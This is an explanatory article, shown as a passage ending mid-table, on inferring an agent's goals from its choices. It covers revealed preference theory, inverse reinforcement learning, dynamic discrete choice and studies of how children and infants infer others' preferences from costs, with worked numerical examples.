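# Inferring an agent's goals from choices that serve the future, competing priorities or other people

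## From a choice to a goal

Inferring goals from choices means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Economists do this when they estimate a shopper's preferences from receipts, and psychologists study how people do it to one another. Computer scientists have written algorithms for it, known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine, and a single act usually fits several goals. For example, a student who stays in to study on a Friday night while her friends go out may enjoy studying, or she may find it dull but want a good grade in next week's exam. She may be keeping a resolution she made in September to work on Fridays, even though she would rather not tonight. Or she may be writing up her notes for a friend who missed the lectures.

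The observer sees only that the student stayed in. To infer a goal from this, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's goals produce its actions. One such model is that she does whatever serves her goals best. Without a model, the observer can't infer anything about her goals, because a student who decided by tossing a coin would also stay in on some Fridays.

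### One evening as a decision problem

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When actions have later consequences, researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (a student is half prepared for an exam a week away), actions (study, go out), transition probabilities (the chance that each action leads to each next state), a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how she reached that state. The reward function gives the worth of each step to her, leaving out its later consequences. The discount factor is the weight of a reward one period away relative to the same reward now. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the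 discounted rewards expected to follow.

Suppose an evening out is worth 3 to her in itself and an evening of study is worth −1. A good grade comes one period later and is worth 10. She gets it with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.4 if she does not, and her discount factor is 0.9. Studying is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.1, and going out is worth 3 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 6.6. She stays in, although going out is worth 4 more to her tonight. With the same rewards and a discount factor below 0.8, she would go out. Another student might care nothing for grades and like studying slightly more than going out, 3.5 against 3. She would also stay in, by the same margin of 0.5.

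In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) describe an observer who knows the environment's states, actions and transition probabilities, and must estimate the agent's reward function and perhaps its discount factor. They assume that the utility of a course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards, but note that other assumptions are possible. For example, an agent collecting gold coins in a maze full of traps might care about the logarithm of the number of coins it carries out, with zero utility if it never gets out, so it gets no utility at the moment it picks up a coin.

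### Revealed preference

Economists worked out a version of the problem for purchases, without time or chance, decades before computer scientists took up the version with sequences of choices. They did so because they worried about how to measure pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes Vilfredo Pareto's argument that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to "start anew" by defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states.

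Samuelson started from the idea that a consumer who buys bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y reveals a preference for x over y. His weak axiom rules out her revealing the opposite preference on another occasion, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule to longer chains of revealed preferences. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that both men assumed an observer who knows the consumer's entire demand function. Real observers have only a finite list of purchases. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), a discussion paper published as a journal article in 1967, showed what an observer can establish from such a list.

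The condition is now called the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a name Hal Varian gave it. A bundle x is revealed preferred to y if the consumer bought x when y cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if y cost strictly less. GARP forbids any cycle of these relations, from one purchase through others and back to the first, that includes a strict one. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases fits some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP. (Concave means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the corresponding average of their utilities.) It is easy to show that GARP is necessary, because a forbidden cycle would require a bundle's utility to exceed itself, but it is surprising that GARP is also sufficient.

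Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, give a small example, to which one may attach goods, say coffees and sandwiches:

| Purchase | Price of a coffee | Price of a sandwich | Bundle bought | Money spent | Utility that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 coffees, 1 sandwich | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 coffees, 2 sandwiches | 8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 coffees, 1 sandwich | 5 | 0 |

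At the first prices, the second bundle would also have cost 6 and the third 4, so the first bundle is revealed preferred to both. At the second prices, she spent 8 when the third bundle would have cost 6 and the first 10, so the second bundle is revealed preferred only to the third. At the third prices, she could afford neither of the other bundles, so her revealed preferences contain no cycle. If she had instead bought the second bundle at prices of 1 and 4, she would have spent 10 when the first bundle cost 8, and no strictly increasing utility function could fit her purchases.

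The utilities in the last column come from a set of inequalities. For every pair of purchases s and t, the utility of bundle s can be at most the utility of bundle t plus λ(t) times the extra cost of s over t at the prices of t, where λ(t) is a positive number representing the value of one more unit of money at purchase t. For the three purchases, λ is 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. An observer can extend the pattern in her past choices to new ones by using the same numbers to estimate the utility of bundles she never bought. Each purchase gives an upper estimate, and the lowest estimate becomes the bundle's utility. For three coffees and one sandwich, the estimates are 0.625, 0.5 and 1, so the bundle gets 0.5.

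The numbers mean little beyond their order. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) notes that any increasing transformation of the function fits equally well, so the purchases don't show that the first bundle is one and a half times as good as the second. Even the order is only partly fixed. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), the only rankings of one purchased bundle above another that all the fitting functions share are those the purchases reveal, directly or through a chain. All of them put the first bundle above the third, but some make the first and second equal. Some tastes never show up in a market. A shopper who likes either extreme better than a mixture will not buy the mixture at fixed prices, which is why Samuelson described such regions of preference as "shrouded in eternal darkness".

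### What consistency leaves open

If the observer places no restriction on the utility function, every set of purchases passes. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant function, under which the consumer is indifferent between all bundles, fits any data. GARP can rule out purchases only because the observer has already assumed that the consumer wants more of something. That assumption is harmless for groceries, but for a student at her desk on a Friday it comes close to assuming what the observer was trying to find out.

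Sen (1977) argued in *Rational Fools* that if a person's utility is whatever number represents her choices, then a consistent egoist, a consistent altruist and a consistent political militant all maximise their own utility. He called this a "remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences and defines preferences by behaviour. He granted that the demand for consistency has empirical content, since people can fail to meet it, but he doubted how often anyone could test it, because an observer watching over time can hardly tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. All four versions of the student can pass such a test, so passing it doesn't show whether her utility is about pleasure, grades, resolve or her friend.

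An observer also cannot always judge consistency without some idea of the motive. In an example of Sen's, a guest leaves the last apple so as not to look greedy, but takes an apple when there is more fruit on the table. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the added fruit is an orange. The guest's choices violate the weak axiom even though her aims do not change. An observer can remove the inconsistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple with other fruit left" as different options, but only someone who already suspects politeness would think of doing so. But if the description of every option includes the occasion on which it came up, no two choices ever concern the same option, no cycle can occur, and the test again rules nothing out.

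The agent's beliefs are a second unknown. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict her next meal badly. Likewise, the student may be studying for an exam without knowing that it took place yesterday. Beck uses such cases to argue against the view, still common among economists, that a preference is only a pattern in choices. He argues that if it were, choices alone would be enough to identify it, and it could not cause the choices it consists of. Defenders of the pattern view reply that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unspecified. The dispute matters less for the student's case than it seems, because someone who holds the pattern view can still distinguish her four possible goals by what she would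 choose under each in other circumstances, which an observer needs to consider on either view.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, show how much an observer must assume even about a perfectly rational agent. Suppose a person always chooses cake over painful death. Her utility might depend on the options she had as well as on what she got, and she might like painful death best when someone imposes it on her without giving her a choice. Her choices could not refute this hypothesis, because it concerns a case in which she makes none. We reject it because it is implausible. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that every theory linking choice to welfare rests on assumptions that no action can test, so it is sensible to make reasonable assumptions openly.

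They add that a good assumption about a person's mistakes can recover a goal that her choices obscure. Suppose that after six heads in a row, a person arranges to get blueberries if a fair coin lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads, and that after six tails she arranges the reverse. Her tastes alone are hard to infer from these choices. But if other bets show that she thinks a run of heads makes tails "due", then she has put blueberries on the side she expects each time, so she likes blueberries better.

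### From noisy choices to probabilities

GARP gives a yes or a no, and one careless purchase can turn the yes into a no. Much of psychology and IRL instead uses a behavioural model with room for error, the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. The agent picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(option i) = exp(η × value of i) / sum over all options j of exp(η × value of j)

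The number η sets how reliably she chooses the best option. At zero she picks at random, and as η grows she comes close to always choosing it. *Social cognition*, a textbook chapter on computational models of how people understand one another, justifies this randomness partly on the grounds that observers often have incomplete information about the person they are watching.

The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the choice. The probability of a hypothesis after a choice is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that choice under the hypothesis. Suppose hypothesis A is that a person values apples 1 unit more than pears, and B is the reverse, with equal prior probabilities and η = 1. She takes an apple with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73 under A and 0.27 under B. After she takes one apple, the observer gives A a probability of 0.73. Each further apple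 multiplies the odds in favor of A by e, about 2.7, so three apples bring them to about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. A pear would divide the odds by e, cancelling the effect of one apple. An observer who initially thought B nine times as likely as A would give A a probability of only 0.69 after three apples.

With η = 3, a single apple gives 0.95. This calculation uses only the product of the preference's strength and the choice's reliability, so an observer who does not know η cannot use counts of apples and pears to distinguish a careful chooser with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference.

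How much an observer can learn from a choice also depends on the alternatives. In the example in *Social cognition*, Rue takes a peach, an apple and an orange over a banana, while Jules takes a peach alone over an apple, an orange and a banana. If every fruit is worth 1, Rue's choice has probability 0.88 and Jules's 0.12. If a peach is worth 4, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.73. The stronger taste for peaches makes Rue's choice only slightly more likely, but Jules's about six times as likely. The chapter adds that Jules may have made a mistake, which a softmax observer has to allow for.

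The two sets of rewards worked out earlier gave studying the same lead of 0.5, so with η = 1 both give the student a probability of 0.62 of staying in. An observer can't distinguish the grade-seeker from the lover of study by watching more Fridays like this one. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it, so her reward function is not identifiable from ordinary Fridays before an exam. If the exam is cancelled, the grade-seeker compares −1 for studying with 3 for going out and stays in with probability 0.02, while the lover of study still stays in with probability 0.62. If the student studies on that one evening, an observer who started with equal probabilities should put 0.97 on love of study. If she goes out, the observer should put only 0.72 on grade-seeking, because someone with a slight preference for studying often goes out too. The 0.97 holds only if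 these are the only two hypotheses, since a resolution about Fridays or a friend who needs notes would also keep her in without an exam.

The same updating applies to a whole sequence of actions, and IRL provides the algorithms for it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis show that the transition probabilities cancel out of the calculation when the observer knows them. If the student works all week and still fails, what she did at each point is evidence about whether she wanted to pass, and her failure adds nothing to that evidence.

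Only the student who enjoys studying gets what she wants from the evening itself. One who studies for the grade is choosing for later gain, and how her choice looks to an observer depends on how much weight she gives to next week. One who studies to keep the resolution is choosing among competing priorities, and she still has the goal she sets aside tonight. One who writes up the notes for her friend is choosing for someone else, and the observer has to ask how much his exam matters to her, or whether she expects something from him in return.

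## Working back from a sequence of actions to a reward function

The student's evening had one choice and one delayed result. In a longer task, the worth of an action also depends on what the agent will do next. Suppose a woman restores an old chair over three evenings, first stripping the paint, then sanding the wood, then varnishing it. On any evening she can instead give up for good, which is worth 0 to her. She may dislike the work but want the chair, in which case stripping and sanding are worth −1 each and varnishing, which finishes the chair, is worth 4. Or she may mildly enjoy the work and not care about the chair, in which case each evening's work is worth 0.5.

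An observer has to work backwards from the last evening to find out what each hypothesis predicts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the woman who wants the chair puts a value of 4 on varnishing, −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 on sanding and −1 + 0.9 × 2.6 = 1.34 on stripping. For the woman who enjoys the work, the values are 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355. One dislikes stripping and the other enjoys it, but its value is nearly the same for both, and both prefer it to giving up. IRL algorithms therefore compare an agent's actions with the values that a candidate reward function implies. This takes a lot of computation, because they have to solve a planning problem for every candidate.

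### The linear programme

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. The basic version needs the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, plus the agent's complete policy, which the observer assumes to be optimal. A policy is optimal if no other action has a higher value in any state. Once the policy is fixed, the values are linear in the rewards: V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where R lists the rewards, P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. Optimality thus becomes a list of linear inequalities. For a woman who finishes every chair she starts, with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the three evenings, they are:

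r₃ ≥ 0

r₂ + 0.9 r₃ ≥ 0

r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃ ≥ 0

Both hypotheses about her satisfy all three. So does a reward of zero for everything, because any action is optimal for an agent to whom nothing matters. A constant utility function fits any set of purchases for the same reason.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the reward functions that make the agent's policy optimal, the one under which it beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The observer caps the size of each reward, then finds the rewards that maximise the sum of the gaps in value between the chosen action and the next best one in each state, minus a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards. This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

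In the chair example, the inferred rewards depend heavily on the penalty, even though her behaviour stays the same. The three gaps add up to r₁ + 1.9 r₂ + 2.71 r₃, where the last reward has the largest weight because it contributes to the gap on every evening. If the penalty is below 1 per unit of reward, the programme sets all three rewards to the cap, and she appears to love the work. If it is between 1.9 and 2.71, only varnishing gets a reward, and she appears to want only the chair. Above 2.71, all three rewards are zero. Stripping doesn't get a negative reward at any penalty, so the programme's results can't show that she made a sacrifice on the first evening.

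Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out two further difficulties. The observer needs a good estimate of the whole policy, which is hard to get for states the agent seldom visits, and in some problems there is no gap to maximise because every action has an equally good alternative. Ng and Russell also gave a version for a finite set of observed sequences. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this version replaces the list of rewards with a weighted sum of each state's features, so the observer only has to find the weights.

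### A probability for each reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer, so their method gives a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer supplies the transition probabilities, the discount factor, a list of observed states and actions, a prior, and a number α, which serves as η in the softmax rule. In their version of the rule, an action's value is calculated as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. They also assume that the agent isn't exploring to learn about its surroundings and that its policy stays the same over time, so each action is a separate piece of evidence.

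With α = 1 and equal priors for the two hypotheses, the chair works out as follows:

| Action observed | Probability if she wants the chair | Probability if she enjoys the work | Posterior that she wants the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips the paint | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sands the wood | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Varnishes it | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The first evening provides almost no evidence, even though the hypotheses disagree completely about whether she is enjoying herself. The evidence comes later, when a woman who wants the chair has almost got it and a woman who likes the work has little of it left to look forward to. Even if she finishes the chair, it remains fairly uncertain which hypothesis is right. The observer would learn much more if she gave up on the third evening, because the probability of her doing so is 0.02 if she wants the chair and 0.38 if she likes the work. The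 posterior probability that she wants the chair would drop from 0.56 to 0.06.

Real problems have too many candidate rewards to list in a table, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through a grid of reward functions and spends more time on the probable ones. It saves computation by keeping the current optimal policy in memory and planning again only when a change in the rewards makes some other action better. The estimate is the average of the samples. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner who is unsure of the agent's standards but wants to do well by them can simply plan for this average reward.

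They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent. One had learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates came closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. When the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. The penalty used to choose between the two accounts of the chair is therefore equivalent to a prior belief about rewards.

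Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the formula for the evidence ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the method. In the posterior that PolicyWalk samples from, the evidence for a reward function is the exponential of the summed values of the observed actions, without the softmax rule's division by the alternatives. A reward function can therefore score higher simply by raising the value of everything the agent does. For the finished chair, this formula would put the odds that she wants it at about 170 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in the table. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restored the division and estimated the agent's reliability along with its rewards.

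### Matching the contents of whole paths

A softmax choice at every step can give equally good paths different probabilities when the paths branch unevenly. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe an example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. A driver who is indifferent between the two possible first turns takes the third route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Ziebart and colleagues instead give each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so equally good routes are equally likely.

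The observer needs a map, a set of demonstrated routes and a list of features. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the reward of a route is their weighted sum. The algorithm averages the feature counts over the demonstrated routes. It starts with arbitrary weights and computes the average counts that a driver with those weights would produce. To do this without listing every route, it works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each road. If the real driver covers more motorway miles than the simulated one, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways, and it keeps adjusting the weights until all the averages match.

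Many distributions over paths would match the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, the most evenly spread, because it adds no preference beyond those the features require. The output is one set of weights and a probability for every path. If the driver's true reward is some weighted sum of these features, a model that matches the averages earns as much of that reward as the driver does, on average, even if it has the wrong weights and so hasn't identified the driver's goal.

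Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted a model with 22 features to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route. The better version of the step-by-step model that Ramachandran and Amir used reached 77.7%. The gain of about one percentage point over that model is useful for predicting traffic, but it is weak evidence about which rule drivers follow.

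The path model gives a posterior of 0.63 that she wants the chair, close to the Bayesian method's 0.67. Finishing has almost the same total reward under both hypotheses, but the reward for stopping halfway differs. If she wants the chair, stopping halfway leaves her with only negative reward, so finishing stands out more clearly from her other options.

The 2008 method works best where the outcome of each action is certain, as on a road map. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when outcomes depend on chance, the method counts luck as part of the agent's randomness, which biases the method towards risky behaviour. Maximum causal entropy, a 2010 version by Ziebart and others, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

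### The same problem in economics

Economists had been working on the problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. They wanted to predict what people would do under untried conditions. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for anyone to measure the effect of a cut directly. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated Danish drivers' preferences from their car purchases and sales. It then used those preferences to simulate other tax rates, and found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most people better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions.

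In John Rust's 1987 model, people in the same situation choose differently because of private shocks to their rewards. Each period, the agent gets a shock to the reward of every action, which the observer can't see, and then picks the best action without error. The woman may give up on the chair one evening because a friend has called. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices look to the observer exactly like softmax choices. To estimate the rewards, Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm takes a candidate reward function, solves the planning problem for it, computes how probable the observed choices were, and repeats the process with a better candidate.

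Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found in 1993 that an observer with plenty of data can skip the repeated planning and calculate the values from how often each choice is made. Suppose the woman strips 80.5% of the old chairs she could restore, sands 93.2% of those she strips and varnishes 98.2% of those she sands. The logarithms of the odds give the values of carrying on, which are 1.42, 2.62 and 4.00. Varnishing has no later consequences, so its reward is 4. The average value of reaching that evening is log(1 + e⁴) = 4.02, slightly more than 4 because she can still drop the chair if something better comes up. The reward of sanding is therefore 2.62 − 0.9 × 4.02 = −1, and the same calculation gives −1 for stripping. With enough chairs, the observer can recover these costs, which the linear programme could not.

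Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' model and the entropy model coincide. In the entropy version, the agent has no private shocks but gets a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. When the scales of the shocks and the bonus correspond, the same rewards produce the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of observed sequences. The vocabularies line up as follows:

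| Inverse reinforcement learning | Dynamic discrete choice |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Flow payoff or per-period utility |
| Policy | Conditional choice probabilities |
| Value of an action | Choice-specific value |
| Softmax choice rule | Multinomial logit |
| Transition probabilities | The agent's beliefs about what follows each choice |
| Entropy bonus | Expected value of the private shocks |

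The two accounts fit any record of her choices equally well, although they describe different people. When she abandons a chair, the economist assumes she had a good reason, while Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a mistake. Someone who wanted to help her would need to know which it was.

Their method also assumes that she chooses imperfectly tonight but perfectly from tomorrow on. Rust's values account for the chance that she will quit later. Quitting would waste the earlier evenings if she wanted the chair but not if she enjoyed the work. With Rust's values, stripping the paint therefore becomes slight evidence that she enjoys the work. The posterior probability that she wants the chair is 0.48 after the first evening and 0.63 after the third.

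In these models the all-zero reward no longer explains everything, since it predicts more or less random choices. But Rawat and Rust note that an observer can always set the reward of an action to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent chooses it. This reward function fits any behaviour perfectly and describes an agent whose choices never depend on its future. It belongs to a large family of equivalent reward functions, linked by what Ng and others called potential shaping. Economists usually get a single answer by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state, as with the 0 for giving up on the chair. If they have that reward wrong, their other estimates will be wrong too, however well the model fits.

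### What researchers use now

The three original algorithms are now mostly starting points. The linear programme is still taught in courses. The Bayesian method was hard to scale up, though *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues that line of work. The maximum entropy method has lasted best, and from 2016 onwards researchers replaced its hand-made features with neural networks and its exact planning with sampled behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of estimated a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

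The original maximum-entropy calculation is still used as a component of newer methods. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, apply it to a mixture of agents with different preferences. In a small grid world, ten simulated walkers preferred grass, ten preferred rocks, and none could enter water. From the 20 unlabelled paths, the algorithm sorted the walkers into groups, estimated each group's preferences and inferred that water was forbidden. It also wrongly classed several ordinary tiles as forbidden, because no walker had a reason to go there.

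Much of the newest work combines the two traditions. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) trains one neural network to estimate the value of each action and another to estimate the expected value of the next state. The reward is the first minus the discounted second, so it can be calculated without specifying the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read serialized fiction and decide after each chapter whether to continue. The model takes the chapters' text as input, and the researchers fix the reward for quitting at zero. A reader may pay for a dull chapter to reach later ones, and the model estimates the value of the current chapter separately from the value of continuing. In robotics, some researchers don't infer the agent's goals at all.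 The visual reward models in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) score task progress directly from camera recordings.

### What the observer has to know already

All these methods depend on assumptions about how the agent sees the world. The older ones need the transition probabilities in advance. The newer ones can estimate them from recorded data, but as Rawat and Rust stress, they still assume that the agent's beliefs match what really happens, so they would give the wrong result for Sam and her wasabi. When the agent's goal is already known, researchers can sometimes infer its beliefs instead. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, Axel Anderson, Rust and two colleagues could safely assume that servers want to win the game, so they used the choice of serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained why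 the players served less well than they could have.

The observer usually fixes the discount factor as well, and a wrong value can make an unpleasant action seem enjoyable. An observer who used a discount factor of 0.5 to analyse the frequencies for the many chairs would infer rewards of 0.07 for stripping and 0.61 for sanding, and would conclude that she enjoyed both.

Finally, the observer assumes a choice rule, usually softmax around the best possible plan. Rawat and Rust doubt that people plan this well, since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, beats every human player at both. They add that little work exists yet on inferring the rewards of agents who plan badly, or on telling whether such an agent chooses badly because it cannot find the best action or because it has a false belief.

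## What the agent gives up as evidence of what it wants

The woman with the old chairs disliked stripping and sanding, but an observer could discover this only by seeing what she did with many chairs. If the observer knows from the start what the agent gives up by taking an action, even one choice can narrow down how much the agent wants the result.

### Lower and upper bounds

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, discuss Sally, who hops over a wall to get a cookie. They write her utility as the reward of the outcome minus the cost of the action, which in the chair example appeared as a negative reward:

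U = R(outcome) − C(action)

Sally could have stayed where she was, which is worth 0. If she chooses without error and hops over the wall, the cookie is worth at least as much to her as the hop costs. If she stays put, it is worth no more than that. Suppose the observer initially thinks the cookie could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to her. Her choice narrows the range as follows:

| | Wall costs her 1 | Wall costs her 8 |
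|---|---|---|
| She goes over it | Cookie is worth 1 to 10 | Cookie is worth 8 to 10 |
| She stays put | Cookie is worth 0 to 1 | Cookie is worth 0 to 8 |

The observer learns most when the agent gives up a lot or refuses to give up a little. If she chooses by the softmax rule, the bounds are no longer strict. With η = 1, she would go over the high wall 27% of the time for a cookie worth only 7, so the observer should treat values just below the bound as less likely but still possible. The bound also applies to the total value she expects from the hop, including a friend's pleasure if she plans to give the cookie away, or whatever she hopes to trade it for tomorrow.

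*The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) points out that the inference also works in the other direction. If the observer knows that the cookie is worth only 2 to Sally and she goes over the wall, the wall must be easy for her. But an observer who knows neither the reward nor the cost learns only that the reward probably exceeds the cost. A cookie worth 9 behind a wall that costs 8 gives her the same utility as a cookie worth 2 behind a wall that costs 1. In the first case she loves cookies and in the second she is good at jumping, so she would behave very differently in the two cases if the wall were higher.

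### Forgone options

Besides spending effort, an agent that takes one thing often gives up another, and an observer can count the best forgone option as part of the sacrifice. Jules took a peach over an apple, an orange and a banana. If each of the three fruits she gave up was worth 1 to her, the peach was worth at least 3. Rue took a peach, an apple and an orange over a banana. The apple and the orange alone were worth more than the banana, so she might have made the same choice even if she slightly disliked peaches.

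The effort needed for the forgone option also matters. In another example from *Social cognition*, Jules takes a peach from a bowl in front of her when the only banana is on a high shelf in another room. If fetching the banana would have taken 2 units of effort, she may still like bananas more than peaches by up to 2 units on the same scale.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people take forgone options into account. They gave 43 students a set of 47 cards, each showing one or more bags of candy and the bag that someone had picked. The students ordered the cards by how strongly the choice suggested a liking for candy X. The card they ranked highest showed someone taking X alone over a bag of four other candies. The lowest-ranked card that could reveal anything about X showed someone taking X and three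 other candies over a single candy. An observer who assumed softmax choices and applied Bayes' rule would have produced nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Jern and colleagues also tried ordering the cards only by how probable each choice would be for someone whose favourite was X. The correlation with the students' order fell to −0.51. Someone who loves X is more likely to pick it over one rival than over two, because softmax choosers make more mistakes when they have more options. But picking X over two rivals is better evidence of loving X, since people with other tastes would do it less often.

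Another 42 students judged the same choices with electric shocks in place of candies, so taking more became the sacrifice. Someone who accepts shocks X and A to avoid shock B probably finds X fairly tolerable, whereas taking candies X and A over candy B is weak evidence of liking X. These students ordered the choices quite differently from those who judged candies, and two versions of the Bayesian model still matched their order well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.93.

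### The naive utility calculus

Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed the naive utility calculus, a general theory of how people make these inferences. According to the theory, people assume from early childhood that others choose the plan with the greatest reward minus cost, and do nothing if every plan's cost exceeds its reward. They then infer the likely costs and rewards from the choice, roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Because the theory describes what people assume about one another, it could be right even if people often fail to maximise utility, just as a theory of intuitive physics can be right even if people's beliefs about motion are false.

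The naive utility calculus is a form of inverse planning. Earlier models usually based the cost of an action on features of the environment, such as the height of a wall. In the naive utility calculus, costs and rewards also vary from person to person, and an observer may have to infer both.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2014) tested whether five- and six-year-olds consider effort when they infer what someone likes. A puppet called Ernie chose a banana over a slice of watermelon when both were on a short box. When the banana was on a tall box that he found tiring to climb, he chose the watermelon. He had taken each fruit once, but 12 of 16 children said that he liked the banana more. In a control condition where neither position was harder to reach, only 7 of 16 picked the corresponding fruit, about what guessing would give.

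The children could also set up an informative choice. The experimenter told them that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, or that another puppet, Grover, preferred clovers to daisies, and asked them to find out whether the puppet could climb the tall box. Of 16 children, 14 put the favourite on the tall box. To see why this helps, suppose a cookie is worth 5 points to Cookie Monster, a cracker is worth 3, and the effort of climbing the short box subtracts 1. If the cookie is on the short box, he will take it however well he climbs. If it is on the tall box, he will go for it only if the effort of climbing subtracts less than 3. The children might have been copying parents who keep treats on high shelves, so the researchers ran another version with two puppets who had different favourites. They put one treat on each box and asked the children which puppet to send in. Twelve of 16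 chose the one whose favourite was on the tall box.

The effort of searching can also be evidence of what an agent wants. When someone pulls three toy frogs in a row from a box of mostly ducks, 20-month-olds infer that she prefers frogs, but they don't infer this if the box is mostly frogs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain the difference by the time and attention it takes to find a frog among ducks.

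Adults can use the same actions to estimate both how difficult and how rewarding an agent finds things. In a 2020 study described in *Social cognition*, people watched agents cross a grid and rated how difficult or rewarding each agent found different parts of it. The full model predicted their ratings better than simpler alternatives did. An observer can learn more from a path than from a single hop, because a detour around a patch of ground suggests that it is hard to cross, while a detour to pick up a package suggests that the agent wants it.

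### Infants

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested 80 babies with animations in which a circle could approach either of two other characters. To reach the first, the circle made a small effort but refused to make a medium one. To reach the second, it made a medium effort but refused to make a large one. If the three levels of effort are 2, 4 and 6, the first character is worth between 2 and 4 to the circle and the second between 4 and 6. The circle reached both equally often, so an observer who only counted its visits would find no difference.

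The babies then saw the circle choose between the two characters with nothing in the way. Babies tend to look longer at events they do not expect, so Liu and colleagues measured how long they watched each choice:

| Obstacle | Babies | Mean time watching the lower-value choice | Mean time watching the higher-value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
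| Ramps of different steepness | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

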